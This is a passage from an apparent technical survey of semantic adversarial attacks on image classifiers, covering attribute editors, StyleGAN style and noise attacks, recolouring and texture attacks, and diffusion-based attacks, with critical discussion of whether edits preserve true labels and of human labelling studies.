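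The team also tested the idea on artificial data, where it could set the number of editable directions $k$ exactly. It made 500 noisy copies of ten digit images, each 10 by 10 pixels, and trained a small network to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The attacker could change a picture only along $k$ fixed directions. The network's accuracy fell as $k$ rose towards 50. Attacks that added something to the picture worked better than attacks that rescaled parts of it, though rescaling is closer to what an editor does.

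A theorem covers a still simpler case, a linear classifier for two round clusters of points with standard deviation $\sigma$. Its error under attack is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(m-kc\,\epsilon)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

provided that $m\ge kc\,\epsilon$. Here $m$ measures how well the classifier separates the clusters, $\epsilon$ limits the change to each coordinate, and $c$ depends on the chosen directions. With $c$ fixed, each extra direction uses up some of the margin $m$, and the guarantee weakens. A weaker guarantee doesn't prove that the attack succeeds more often, however, and Joshi and colleagues say that the analysis doesn't apply directly to deep networks.

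Their comparison with pixel attacks also needs caution. They gave the pixel attacks an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 1.74, the largest change that their multi-attribute edits had made to any pixel value. If the values run from $-1$ to $1$, as is common for such editors, this is 87% of the range. The Carlini–Wagner attack reduced accuracy to 0%, the best attribute attack to 1%, and projected gradient descent to 26.2%. An attacker with a limit this large could replace most of the photograph, so the 26.2% probably reflects how the team ran projected gradient descent rather than an advantage of semantic edits.

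### A moustache on a face labelled "female"

In a test photograph of a woman, the AttGAN attack can add a moustache and change her eyebrows, and the Fader Networks can reshape her nose or make her face fuller. The experiment keeps the original label, so it counts an error if the classifier labels the edited photograph "male". But people who see the edited photograph might also say "male", and then the classifier is right. The attack succeeds only if they still see a woman.

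The classifier receives only the picture. If an edited photograph of a woman convincingly shows a man, no classifier could recover the original label from it, so failing to do so is not a weakness. This holds even if the label is taken to describe the person photographed, who is still a woman.

Joshi and colleagues report no human labelling of the edited faces in their main text. They acknowledge that attributes are "often difficult to decouple", but discuss this as an obstacle to training the editor, not as a threat to the labels. This problem is usually called attribute entanglement, meaning that editing one attribute also changes others. *A comprehensive survey on semantic facial attribute editing using generative adversarial networks* (2022) gives the example of an editor that adds glasses when asked to make a person older. It traces entanglement to real biological relations between attributes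 and to accidents of the training data.

The effect of correlated data is easiest to see in an older way of editing. The user averages the codes of all faces that have an attribute, subtracts the average code of all faces that lack it, and adds the difference to a new face's code. Suppose, as a simplification, that each attribute $j$ contributes a fixed vector $v_j$ to the code of every face that has it. The difference for attribute $i$ is then

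$$d_i=v_i+\sum_{j\neq i}\big[P(j\mid i)-P(j\mid \text{not } i)\big]\,v_j .$$

The vector for attribute $i$ also includes every other attribute that is more common among faces with $i$ than among faces without it, in proportion to the difference in frequency. *Sampling Generative Networks* (2016) reports that 42% of the faces marked male in CelebA smile, compared with 58% of the others. The vector for "male" therefore includes $-0.16$ of a smile. The same imbalance added gender to the smile vector, and users of an online smile editor could see the effect. Balancing the data removed it. The problem is much worse for moustaches. If all the faces with moustaches are men, and men make up 40% of the rest, adding a moustache also makes 60% of the change from female to male.

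In *Covering up bias in CelebA-like datasets with Markov blankets*, Prabhu, Yap and colleagues (2019) compared the directions for different attributes in the latent space of Glow, a reversible network that turns faces into codes and back. The more strongly two attributes were associated in the data, the smaller the angle between their directions (a correlation of $-0.74$ between association and cosine distance). In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019), moving a CelebA face along the direction for heavy make-up sometimes added or removed a beard.

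Correlated training data also cause problems for Fader Networks and AttGAN, even though they don't subtract averages. A Fader Network's code is supposed to contain no information about the edited attribute, such as eyeglasses. If men in the training data wear glasses more often than women, a code that contains information about gender also contains some about glasses. An encoder that removes all information about glasses must therefore remove some about gender, and the decoder may then infer gender from the glasses value. Real encoders remove this information imperfectly, so we can't infer the size of the effect from this argument.

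AttGAN's training is meant to prevent this. Its classifier checks the other attributes along with the requested one, and "male" is among the 13 attributes in the pretrained version that Prabhu and colleagues tested. Joshi and colleagues also used a pretrained version with 13 attributes. But the check is only as reliable as the classifier. When Prabhu and colleagues added a moustache to a young or less masculine face, the rest of the face turned into that of an older, more rugged man. They show a few examples and don't report how often this happens, but the edit is very similar to the one in the attack on the gender classifier.

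The attack also makes rare leaks between attributes more important. Someone who uses the editor normally might seldom see a person's apparent gender change, but the attacker follows the gradient of a gender classifier's loss, which is steepest for edits that add masculine features to a woman's face or feminine features to a man's. Entanglement that is mild on average can therefore be severe in the pictures the search returns.

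Real changes in how masculine or feminine the faces look may explain part of the gap between the editors. AttGAN, which has some protection for gender, gave the weaker optimised attacks, while Fader Networks reduced the classifier's accuracy to 1%. But the gradient search also performed poorly on AttGAN, which could explain the gap equally well, and only human labels could separate the two explanations. Joshi and colleagues also found that the classifier often kept the original label for edited faces with severe visual damage. Since damage alone often didn't change the label, it is more plausible that some of the label changes reflect real changes in how masculine or feminine the face looks.

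An attacker who knows which attribute to protect can reduce the problem. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019) finds directions for attributes in a face GAN and reports a correlation of 0.52 between those for gender and eyeglasses, and 0.49 between those for gender and age. To stop an edit along a direction $n_1$ from affecting gender, the method subtracts the part of $n_1$ that lies along the gender direction $n_2$ (both of length 1):

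$$n_1' = n_1-(n_1^\top n_2)\,n_2 .$$

With both age and gender protected this way, the editor could add glasses without visibly changing either. The correction removes only the changes to each attribute that a single straight direction captures, and an adversarial search would concentrate on the changes that remain.

### Changing a face without changing the person

Face recognition uses a label, identity, that these edits should be less likely to change, since a person who dyes their hair or puts on glasses is still the same person. *SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) attacks face verification, in which a network turns each photograph into a list of numbers and accepts two photographs as the same person if their lists are close enough. The attacker edits a photograph of person A so that the system accepts it as person B. The system's owner sets the required closeness by choosing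 a false positive rate, the share of pairs of different people that the system wrongly accepts.

The team used StarGAN, another attribute editor, and chose 17 attributes, such as hair colour and a slightly open mouth, because changing them should preserve the person's identity. Let $c$ be the photograph's original attributes and $c^{\text{new}}$ the same list with one attribute changed. The obvious attack blends the two lists using a single number $\alpha$ and searches for the value that brings the picture closest to B, but it succeeded at most 0.31% of the time.

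The successful version blends inside the editor. StarGAN's encoder turns the photograph and an attribute list into a feature map, a large array of intermediate values, from which its decoder draws the picture. The attack mixes the feature maps for the two lists:

$$f^*=\beta\odot G_{\text{enc}}(x,c)+(1-\beta)\odot G_{\text{enc}}(x,c^{\text{new}}).$$

The array $\beta$ has one entry between 0 and 1 for every value in the feature map, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The search adjusts $\beta$ until the decoded picture is close enough to B, and it penalises differences between neighbouring entries so that the mixture varies smoothly across the face.

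At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the attack succeeded in at least 99% of attempts against each of four networks, averaged over the 17 attributes. At 1 in 10,000, the average success rates ranged from 77% to 96%. Colour changes such as pale skin worked better than local shape changes such as arched eyebrows, which Qiu and colleagues take as a sign that the networks are more robust to changes in shape.

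The named attribute contributes less to these results than one would expect from the method's name. Before the blending, the picture with the new attribute fooled the networks at most 0.31% of the time, even when the team counted the best of all 17 edits. The attack succeeds because the search can adjust thousands of separate mixing weights in $\beta$. In the street-scene version of the attack, the feature map has 262,144 values, more than the picture's 196,608 colour values. The attribute determines which two versions of the face the attacker can mix, but the search has about as much freedom as a pixel attack.

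This also affects whether the original label still applies. The gender experiment has only two classes, so any edit that accidentally shifts gender cues towards the other class helps the attacker. An accidental change of identity would rarely make person A look like one particular person B, which fits the near-total failure of the plain edits. But the search over $\beta$ deliberately pushes the picture towards B. One could check the label by showing people the result next to other photographs of A and B and asking whom it shows.

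Qiu and colleagues ran a user study of realism, collecting 2,620 answers from 77 people. Participants saw an original photograph and an attacked version for two seconds and chose the one that looked more reasonable. At the strictest setting, they chose the SemanticAdv picture over the original 39% of the time and the Carlini–Wagner picture 30% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean that the attacked picture looked as reasonable as the original. The researchers did not ask participants who the pictures showed.

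Transfer to other systems also leaves open whether the edited pictures really look like B. Pictures made against one network at the strictest setting fooled Face++, a commercial service, 67.7% of the time at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. The best pixel attack reached 56.1%, and unedited photographs passed as B 2% of the time. In Song and colleagues' digit experiment, weak transfer supported the human labels because independent networks mostly agreed with them. Strong transfer could mean that face recognition systems share a weakness, or that the pictures really have started to look like B. Ordinary pixel attacks also fooled Face++, so shared weaknesses account for at least some of the transfer.

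For street scenes, Qiu and colleagues attack a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel. They insert a car beside a pedestrian and search for a blend that makes the network miss the pedestrian. In another example, an inserted car makes the network label a cyclist as a pedestrian. They report no success rate for these two scenes. The true labels are easier to defend here than in either face experiment, because anyone can check that the car doesn't cover the person.

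### Entanglement in newer editors

Image editors have improved greatly since 2019, but entanglement remains a problem. *AttDiff-GAN* (2026) describes diffusion-based face editors whose directions for different attributes are coupled, which makes it hard to preserve unrelated details. In *Training-Free Disentangled Text-Guided Image Editing via Sparse Latent Constraints* (2025), an existing editor asked to give a man bangs also gave him what looked like make-up and altered his identity. The paper's method, which restricts the edit to fewer latent variables, avoided both changes in this example.

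The broadest recent evidence comes from *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which audited three open-weight editors that follow written instructions. Each editor applied 20 instructions, such as to show the person as a doctor or a cleaner, to each of 84 portraits balanced by race, gender and age. None of the instructions asked for a different race, skin tone or gender. Two AI models scored all 5,040 results, and three people scored each picture in a sample of 1,000.

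By the AI models' scores, 14% of the edits to portraits of Indian people changed the person's apparent race, compared with 1% for white people. Between 62% and 71% of all edits lightened the skin. Human raters reported less lightening than the models' scores indicated. On a scale where 3 means no change, the human scores averaged about 3.2 and the models' scores roughly 3.5 to 3.6. Most edits preserved apparent gender, with average human scores between 1.34 and 1.50 on a five-point scale where 1 means no change, but nobody was searching for edits that changed it.

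Better editor design also appears to reduce unintended changes. *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models* (2026) studies a system that stores a person's face in a set of vectors called tokens. Learned directions could add a beard or remove glasses without affecting other attributes, even when the system had few tokens. Swapping whole tokens between two people changed several features together if each token described several parts of the face, so the paper recommends using enough tokens to keep those parts separate. An evaluator who wants trustworthy labels has good reason to choose such an editor, but an attacker who only wants a high success rate does not, since an unintended edit that changes the true label also changes the classifier's answer.

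## Changing colour, texture and pose through a generator's layers

An attribute editor can change only the attributes its makers chose. An attacker can make a wider range of changes by working inside a generator that has no named attributes. Such a generator builds a picture in stages, and the stage the attacker alters largely determines whether the edit changes pose, shape, colour or fine texture.

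### How StyleGAN divides the work

*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, the forerunner of the StyleGAN2 network used in Latent-HSJA. To generate a face, StyleGAN starts with a 4 by 4 grid and doubles its width and height eight times, up to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. It has two layers at each of the nine sizes, or 18 in total. Each cell of the first grid corresponds to 256 by 256 pixels of the final picture, so the earliest layers can control only large-scale features, such as which way the head faces. Later layers add detail to this layout.

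A small network first converts the latent code $z$ into a second code, from which each layer computes its own set of numbers, the layer's style. Suppose $h_i$ is one of the layer's feature maps, a grid that records how strongly some learned feature is present at each position. The style rescales and shifts it:

$$h_i' = a_i\,\frac{h_i-\mu(h_i)}{\sigma(h_i)}+b_i .$$

Here $\mu(h_i)$ and $\sigma(h_i)$ are the map's mean and standard deviation, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ come from the style. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes the overall strength that earlier layers gave the feature, so each style mostly affects its own layer. Since $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the same at every position, a style can strengthen a feature across the picture but can't place it in one corner.

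Copying styles from one face to another shows what each group of layers controls. Copying the styles of the 4×4 and 8×8 grids changes a face's pose, general hair style, face shape and eyeglasses to match the other face, but leaves its colours unchanged. The styles of the 16×16 and 32×32 grids control smaller facial features and whether the eyes are open. Those of the larger grids mainly control the colour scheme and the finest surface detail. StyleGAN2's layers have a similar division of control. The generator in *FurryGAN* (2022), which is based on StyleGAN2, also produces a mask of the foreground object, and the mask follows whichever picture supplied the coarse styles, which are those of the smaller grids.

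Every layer also receives noise, a grid of independent random numbers. Because the noise differs from picture to picture, the network learns to use it for details whose exact placement doesn't matter, such as individual hairs. Drawing new noise leaves pose and identity unchanged. But an attacker chooses the noise instead of drawing it at random. The experiments in *One Model to Reconstruct Them All* (2020) show that StyleGAN's noise can encode more than random detail.

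### Searching through styles and noise

Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, turned both sets of variables into an attack. They extended the work in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021). Write $u$ for all the styles, $\eta$ for all the noise and $g(u,\eta)$ for the resulting picture. Starting from a randomly generated picture, the attack repeats

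$$u_{k+1}=u_k-\epsilon_u\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{u} J(g(u_k,\eta_k),\,y_t)\big),$$

and can update $\eta$ in the same way with its own step size $\epsilon_\eta$. The target $y_t$ is a class of the attacker's choice or, in an untargeted attack, the class that the classifier considers least likely. This is the fast gradient sign method repeated on latent variables instead of pixels. An attacker can also update only some of the layers. To attack a photograph, the attacker has to invert it first.

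The attack sets no limit on how far the pixels may change. It restrains the edits only by taking small steps and stopping as soon as the classifier errs. Each step moves each style value by 0.004 or 0.005. On LSUN, a large collection of scenes and objects, untargeted attacks needed 6.8 steps on average when they changed only styles and 3.7 when they changed only noise. A typical style-only search therefore moved no style value by more than about 0.03. Poursaeed and colleagues describe the noise edits as barely visible, so the noise-only attacks are not really semantic.

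For segmentation and object detection, the 2021 paper uses SPADE, a generator that draws a scene from a map giving the class of every region. SPADE also rescales and shifts its feature maps, but by amounts that vary from place to place, and the attack searches over those amounts. In segmentation, the class map provides the true label for every pixel, so the attack raises the network's error against that map. This assumes that the edited image still matches the class map.

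The paper then trained each network on a mixture of ordinary and attacked pictures.

| Task and measure | Original network, clean | Original network, attacked | Retrained network, clean | Retrained network, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN scenes, accuracy | 88.9% | 0.0% | 89.5% | 78.4% |
| Gender of faces, accuracy | 95.7% | 0.0% | 96.2% | 83.6% |
| Segmentation, pixel accuracy | 67.9% | 2.7% | 69.1% | 60.2% |
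| Detection, average precision | 39.0% | 2.0% | 40.2% | 33.7% |

The method produces the zeros because the search runs until the classifier makes a mistake. The figures for the retrained networks therefore depend on when the search stops, or on which network the images were made to fool. They don't show that a longer attack would fail.

Adversarial training on pixel noise usually lowers accuracy on clean pictures, but training on the generator's adversarial pictures raised it slightly on every task. Poursaeed and colleagues credit the generator, which keeps the training pictures close to real ones. They used only pictures that fooled the classifier within ten steps. But the gains are about a point or less, and in the 2019 version accuracy on LSUN fell from 87.7% to 87.6%, so there is stronger evidence that this training does no harm than that it helps.

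Retraining also made the network more accurate against attacks it was not trained on. The paper reports an average accuracy of 42.1% on unfamiliar attacks, against 36.5% for the closest rival, which trains on altered pictures that stay within a limit on a learned measure of visual similarity. But the rival's average includes the StyleGAN attack, on which it scored 18.3%, while the StyleGAN method's average excludes that attack. On the three attacks that neither method trained on (pixel noise, spatial distortion and recolouring), the StyleGAN method still averages 46.5%, against the rival's 43.0%. It is also far more accurate on clean pictures (89.5% against 72.4%).

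Poursaeed and colleagues also tried training on pictures made with Song and colleagues' method. This lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 to 1.4 points, which they attributed to the quality of the pictures. Wrong labels may also have contributed, since Song and colleagues' labellers had rejected more than a tenth of the digits.

### What people saw in the StyleGAN pictures

To check the labels, Poursaeed and colleagues showed 4,800 attacked LSUN pictures to workers on Mechanical Turk, with three workers per picture and an "Other" option for anything that fitted no class. The majority chose the intended class for 98.7% of the style edits and 99.7% of the noise edits. In a separate test, workers judged whether pictures were real or fake. They called 70.8% of the style edits real, compared with 74.7% of unattacked StyleGAN pictures, which means that many edited pictures looked fake to people but still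 clearly showed the right class.

These rates of label preservation are far better than Song and colleagues', but LSUN is a favourable test. A short search through the outputs of a generator trained only on bedrooms is unlikely to end at a church. The face generator produces both men and women, so the gender attack has the same labelling problem as Joshi and colleagues' edits, but the study included no faces. In the 2019 version, the team acknowledges that the attack made some women's faces more masculine and removed men's beards.

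Gowal and colleagues, who train classifiers on mixed style codes, had warned that coarse changes might affect the label. Poursaeed and colleagues disagree in their 2021 paper, writing that "coarse stylistic changes do not alter the label" and giving gender as their example. This is hard to accept, because the coarse styles control face shape, which people use to judge gender, and some of the faces in their own examples became more masculine. Retraining on the attacked faces did raise clean accuracy by half a point, which would be surprising if most of them had the wrong label, but this doesn't show how many did.

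### Perturbing the layers directly

Styles and noise are inputs that StyleGAN's designers provided. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, instead changed the numbers that pass between a generator's layers. They used a version of BigGAN that draws pictures of 512 by 512 pixels, and treated it as a chain of layers $g_1,\dots,g_n$. The output of layer $i$ becomes

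$$g_i'(a_{i-1})=g_i(a_{i-1})+p_i\odot\sigma_i ,$$

where $a_{i-1}$ is the output of the layer before, $p_i$ is the perturbation and $\sigma_i$ records how much each value normally varies. Without $\sigma_i$, the same perturbation would barely affect some values and swamp others.

The search tries to make the classifier assign the image to a randomly chosen target class. It first limits the total size of all the $p_i$ to 1, then raises the limit by 3% plus 0.1 after every step. It stops at the first success, so the final size gives a rough measure of how robust the classifier is. In one example, the search gave a volcano a darker sky, a lava eruption and a rocky outcrop, and the classifier labelled it "goldfish", though a person would still call it a volcano.

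Five judges checked the labels in two rounds. They first voted on whether the unedited picture showed the requested class, and those who accepted it then voted on the edited one. In each experiment, they rejected about 53 of roughly 192 unedited pictures (28%). The classifier under test had assigned all of these pictures to the requested class, so a classifier's prediction can match the conditioning label even when most people reject the unedited picture. The judges may have rejected some pictures because they did not know the ImageNet class, such as a particular species of bird, although they could search the web for examples.

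Dunn and colleagues then restricted the search to the first, middle or last six layers. The table gives the average size of the perturbation that fooled each classifier. Sizes are comparable only within a column, because a perturbation of the same size has different effects at different layers.

| Classifier | All layers | First six | Middle six | Last six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
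| EfficientNet, ordinary training | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training ($\ell_2$) | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training ($\ell_\infty$) | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |

Adversarial training on pixel noise made the classifiers much harder to fool with changes to the generator's last layers, which control fine texture and edges, but about three times easier to fool with changes to its first layers, which control shape and layout. Dunn and colleagues suggest that ordinary classifiers rely on texture, whereas pixel-robust ones have learned to ignore it and so depend more on coarse features, including unreliable ones such as the background. The two robust networks are also much less accurate on ImageNet (55% and 58%, against 76% and 85% for the ordinary ones), which might explain part of the difference. On MNIST, adversarial training made no difference against coarse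 edits.

When the search could change all layers, it succeeded on more than 80% of the accepted pictures for every classifier, after the judges removed edits that changed the class. This is stronger evidence than a success rate based on conditioning labels, because people confirmed the class of both the starting picture and the result.

The face experiment in the same paper had no independent judges. The attack tried to make a classifier predict ten attributes at once, including "Eyeglasses" and "Bald". Dunn and colleagues inspected the faces and judged that the predicted attributes generally hadn't become accurate. An edit that draws a pair of glasses would make "Eyeglasses" a correct prediction, and checking only that the picture still shows a face wouldn't detect this.

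Perturbing the generator's layers gives the attacker many more variables to adjust than searching the latent code does. The generator also constrains the output less, because later layers may receive combinations of values that no latent code would produce. As in SemanticAdv, much of the attack's strength may come from this extra freedom.

### Colour and texture attacks without a latent search

Attackers can also change colour without a generator. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, describe each pixel by its hue (position on the colour wheel), saturation (how vivid it is) and value (brightness). The attack shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture by two numbers:

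$$x_H^*=(x_H+\delta_H)\bmod 1,\qquad x_S^*=\operatorname{clip}(x_S+\delta_S,0,1),\qquad x_V^*=x_V .$$

The attack tries up to 1,000 random pairs of hue and saturation shifts, starting with small changes in saturation, and stops when the classifier mislabels the image. It reduced a standard network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.6% to 5.7%, and more than 14% of the images needed only one attempt. The adversarially trained Madry network's accuracy fell from 87.3% to 8.4%, because changing the hue produces a very large change in any pixel norm.

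Hosseini and Poovendran argue that recoloured images keep their correct labels because of "shape bias", the finding that people name new objects mainly by shape. They report no labelling study. The argument is plausible for CIFAR-10, whose classes include ships, horses and trucks, but the images are very small, and viewers may need colour to identify the object in some of them.

Later attacks recolour only parts of a picture. Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019), in *ColorFool*, choose colours for each region from ranges that look natural to people, and *Natural Color Fool* (2022) draws on a library of realistic colours. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, use a network that colours greyscale photographs, guided by a few colour hints. Their attack, cAdv, changes the hints and their positions until the classifier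 gives the target class. To avoid absurd results, it supplies true colours for things the network colours confidently, such as a grey road, and leaves more freedom for things that could plausibly be many colours, such as an umbrella.

When the attack changed the colouring network's weights instead, the colours became unrealistic and often resembled those of the target class. One attack turned the road blue and made a classifier label a car as a tench, a kind of fish. The car was still clearly visible, so the classifier must have relied heavily on colour.

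Bhattad and colleagues' other attack, tAdv, copies texture. It uses a pretrained network to measure which features of a picture tend to occur together, then shifts these statistics towards those of another picture. The attack worked best when the other picture was the one from the target class that most resembled the original. Both attacks made the classifier assign the target class to ImageNet pictures at least about 98% of the time.

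In their user study, workers saw an attacked picture beside the original for three seconds and picked the realistic one. They chose the attacked picture 47.6% of the time for cAdv and 43.3% for tAdv, where guessing would give 50%. The paper calls these averages, but they are the results for the best of four variants of each attack, and the worst variants scored 42.7% and 40.6%. Nobody asked the workers which class a picture showed. This omission matters for tAdv because the attack deliberately adds the target class's texture.

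A newer study, *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), is less favourable. It had 346 people rate single pictures from "definitely modified" to "definitely real". The hue shift, cAdv, *Natural Color Fool* and three diffusion attacks all failed its test of whether attacked and real pictures get practically the same ratings. The attacks had to fool an adversarially trained network, which probably forced larger changes than Bhattad and colleagues needed. The study's definition treats label preservation as a separate condition, which the ratings don't measure, so a picture of a bright purple bus could be rated "definitely modified" even though its label is still correct.

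A learned generator can change pose and shape, which these recolouring methods cannot. It can also make coordinated changes, such as darkening the volcano's sky as lava appears. However, the attacker must either start from a generated picture, which people may reject even before it is edited, or invert a real photograph and accept the errors that introduces. The attacker is also limited to variations the generator has learned, and GANs are known to miss some of the variations in their training data. The hue shift starts from a real photograph with a known label and changes only two numbers, so the edit is easy to describe exactly. Because a generator can change more, it is harder to be sure in advance that the edited picture will still match its label.

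### The same edit under two tasks

Whether an edit preserves the label also depends on which labels the oracle can choose from. Suppose an attacker turns a green tomato red. If the classifier separates tomatoes from cucumbers, the correct label is still "tomato", and a changed prediction is an error. If it sorts ripe fruit from unripe, the correct label changes to "ripe", so predicting "ripe" is right.

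Texture works the same way. Giving a plain cotton armchair the surface of velvet doesn't change the correct label for a classifier that separates chairs from tables, but it does for one that identifies fabrics. ImageNet's thousand classes include pieces of furniture as well as velvet and wool, with separate classes for oranges and lemons, and for red and Arctic foxes. A colour or texture attack that preserves the true label for most of these classes may therefore change it for others.

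Whether a change of pose should change a model's output depends on the task. If a picture of a person standing in a kitchen is edited so that the person is lying on the floor, a person detector should give the same answer, but a fall detector should not. Smaller changes can matter too, such as turning a thumb from up to down in a picture given to a system that reads hand signals.

No group of a generator's layers can be edited without risk of changing the correct label in some task. In a face generator, the late layers set the colour scheme. Editing them may be harmless in a gender task if the edit alters the background, but it could change the correct answer when the task is to name the person's hair colour. Editing the early layers can turn a head without changing the person's identity, but those layers also set the shape of the face. An attacker who claims that a whole family of edits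 preserves the label has to check this against the classes of the particular task, including those that differ only in the property being edited.

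## Attacks with diffusion models: latent codes, guided sampling and prompts

A GAN generates an image in one pass, whereas a diffusion model generates it over many small steps, usually guided by a text prompt. An attacker can therefore change the starting noise, alter the unfinished image at each step, or change the prompt.

All three kinds of attack rely on the same equation. During training, a diffusion model sees pictures mixed with random noise $w$:

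$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,w .$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean picture, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $t$ rises, so the noise increases with $t$. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ is trained to predict the noise in $x_t$. Replacing $w$ with this prediction and solving the equation for $x_0$ gives an estimate of the clean picture. The DDIM sampler then puts the estimate and the prediction back into the equation, with $\bar\alpha_{t-1}$ in place of $\bar\alpha_t$, to get $x_{t-1}$, a slightly less noisy picture.

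DDIM adds no randomness during sampling, so the same starting noise always gives the same picture, and an attacker can run the steps backwards to invert a photograph. The first sampling steps settle the layout of a picture and the last ones fill in detail, so an attacker who inverts only the last quarter of the steps can change surfaces and colours but will struggle to change the direction a head faces.

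### Inverting a photograph and changing its latent code

DiffAttack, from *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023), runs Stable Diffusion backwards over the last five of 20 steps. It then adjusts the resulting code to minimise a sum of three terms, each with its own weight:

$$-\lambda_1 J(x',y)+\lambda_2\operatorname{Var}(C)+\lambda_3\|S-S_0\|^2 .$$

The first term rewards a high classifier loss $J$ on the finished picture $x'$. The second term uses cross-attention, the part of the denoising network that links regions of the picture to words in the prompt. The cross-attention map $C$ normally has high values where the named object is. The term falls as the map gets flatter and so indicates the object's location less clearly. The hope is that a change that disrupts this network will also disrupt classifiers the attacker has never seen. The third term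 uses self-attention, which links regions of the picture to one another and so reflects the layout. It keeps the new self-attention map $S$ close to the original map $S_0$.

DiffAttack is meant to change the picture only slightly. As with norm-bounded attacks, the argument for keeping the original label is that so little has changed that the picture must still show the same thing. People do notice the changes fairly often, though. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, showed eight people single pictures and asked whether each was original or modified. The participants called 57% of the DiffAttack pictures original, compared with 91.5% of untouched ones. The cross-attention term also weakens the argument for keeping the label a little, because it rewards changes that hide the object from a network that has learned fairly well what the object's name means.

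Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks via Diffusion Models*, present two more attacks that start with inversion. The one they call semantic transformation inverts a photograph $x_0$ in 40 steps and then repeats this loop:

1. Generate a picture $\hat x_0$ from the current code in 15 steps.
2. Adjust the code, the diffusion model's own weights, or both, to lower $\text{LPIPS}(x_0,\hat x_0)-D_{KL}\big(f(x_0),f(\hat x_0)\big)$.
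3. If the classifier's label has changed, generate the picture again in 40 steps, and stop if the label is still different.

The LPIPS term keeps the new picture similar to the old one, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far the classifier's output has moved. When the attacker has no access to the target's internals, an ordinary ImageNet network replaces the classifier in step 2. The target was a ResNet-18 that recognises 307 celebrities with 89% accuracy, and the attack succeeds if the ResNet-18 names a different celebrity. FID compares the overall statistics of two sets of pictures, and lower is better.

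| Attack on 500 celebrity photographs | Success | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None (untouched photographs) | – | 30.7 |
| Code only, target's gradients | 100% | 37.9 |
| Model weights only, target's gradients | 99.2% | 36.6 |
| Code and weights, target's gradients | 99.4% | 36.7 |
| Code only, substitute network | 59.2% | 115.0 |
| Model weights only, substitute network | 100% | 96.9 |
| Code and weights, substitute network | 100% | 94.4 |
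| Latent masking, six variants | 98.8–99.8% | 64.4–67.1 |

The edits are small and tend to sit in one part of the face when the attack uses the target's gradients, but they spread over the whole picture when it uses the substitute, which was never trained to tell people apart. Wang and colleagues describe their results with the substitute as unrealistic and dissimilar to the original.

The diffusion model constrains this attack less than a GAN would. Its latent code has as many numbers as the picture (196,608), and DDIM is nearly reversible, so almost any picture has a code, even one covered in pixel noise. A GAN with 128 latent variables can't generate most pictures. The faces still look like faces mainly because of the LPIPS term and early stopping. Retraining the diffusion model's weights as well loses even more of what the model had learned about faces.

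Latent masking, the other attack, needs no optimisation. It inverts the victim's photograph and a photograph of another person, and copies part of the second code into the first:

$$\hat x_T=(1-m)\odot x_T^{s}+m\odot x_T^{t}.$$

The mask $m$ selects the places that most influence the classifier's answer. The attack starts with the most important places and lowers the threshold until the label changes, which takes about 20 seconds per picture.

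There is little reason to expect the true label to remain correct after this change. The task is to identify a person, and the mask selects the features that identify people, which Wang and colleagues list as the nose, eyes, chin and forehead. Once enough of another person's eyes and nose have been transferred, the picture may show that person, or nobody in particular, and in either case a changed prediction is not an error. FID can't show whether the label is still correct, because a flawless face swap would also score well. In the same paper's gender experiment, pictures from the GAN-based Latent-HSJA had a better (lower) FID than untouched photographs (28.6 against 30.7).

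### Pushing the picture at every step

*AdvDiff* (2023) doesn't need a photograph. It starts from random noise, tells the diffusion model which class to draw, and adds a push from the target classifier after each step:

$$x_{t-1}\leftarrow x_{t-1}+s\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_{x_{t-1}}\log p_f(y_{\text{tar}}\mid x_{t-1}).$$

Here $p_f$ is the classifier's confidence, $y_{\text{tar}}$ is the wrong class the attacker wants, $s$ sets the strength of the guidance towards that class, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the amount of randomness in the step. After generating a picture, the attack uses the classifier's gradient on that picture to correct the starting noise, then generates again. The diffusion model steers the picture towards the requested class while the classifier's gradient steers it towards $y_{\text{tar}}$, so the picture's true label depends on which influence is stronger.

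There is a theory behind this kind of guidance. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, summarise it. It comes from Zhang, Zhang and Wischik's *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (2023), which treats adversarial examples as samples from a product of two distributions:

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x)\;\propto\;\underbrace{e^{-c\,\mathcal L(x,\,y_{\text{tar}})}}_{p_{\text{vic}}}\;\underbrace{e^{-d(x_{\text{ori}},\,x)}}_{p_{\text{dis}}} .$$

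The victim distribution $p_{\text{vic}}$ favours pictures for which the classifier's loss $\mathcal L$ on the wrong class is low. The distance distribution $p_{\text{dis}}$ favours pictures close to the original $x_{\text{ori}}$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log p_{\text{adv}}(x)=-c\,\mathcal L(x,y_{\text{tar}})-d(x_{\text{ori}},x)+\text{constant},$$

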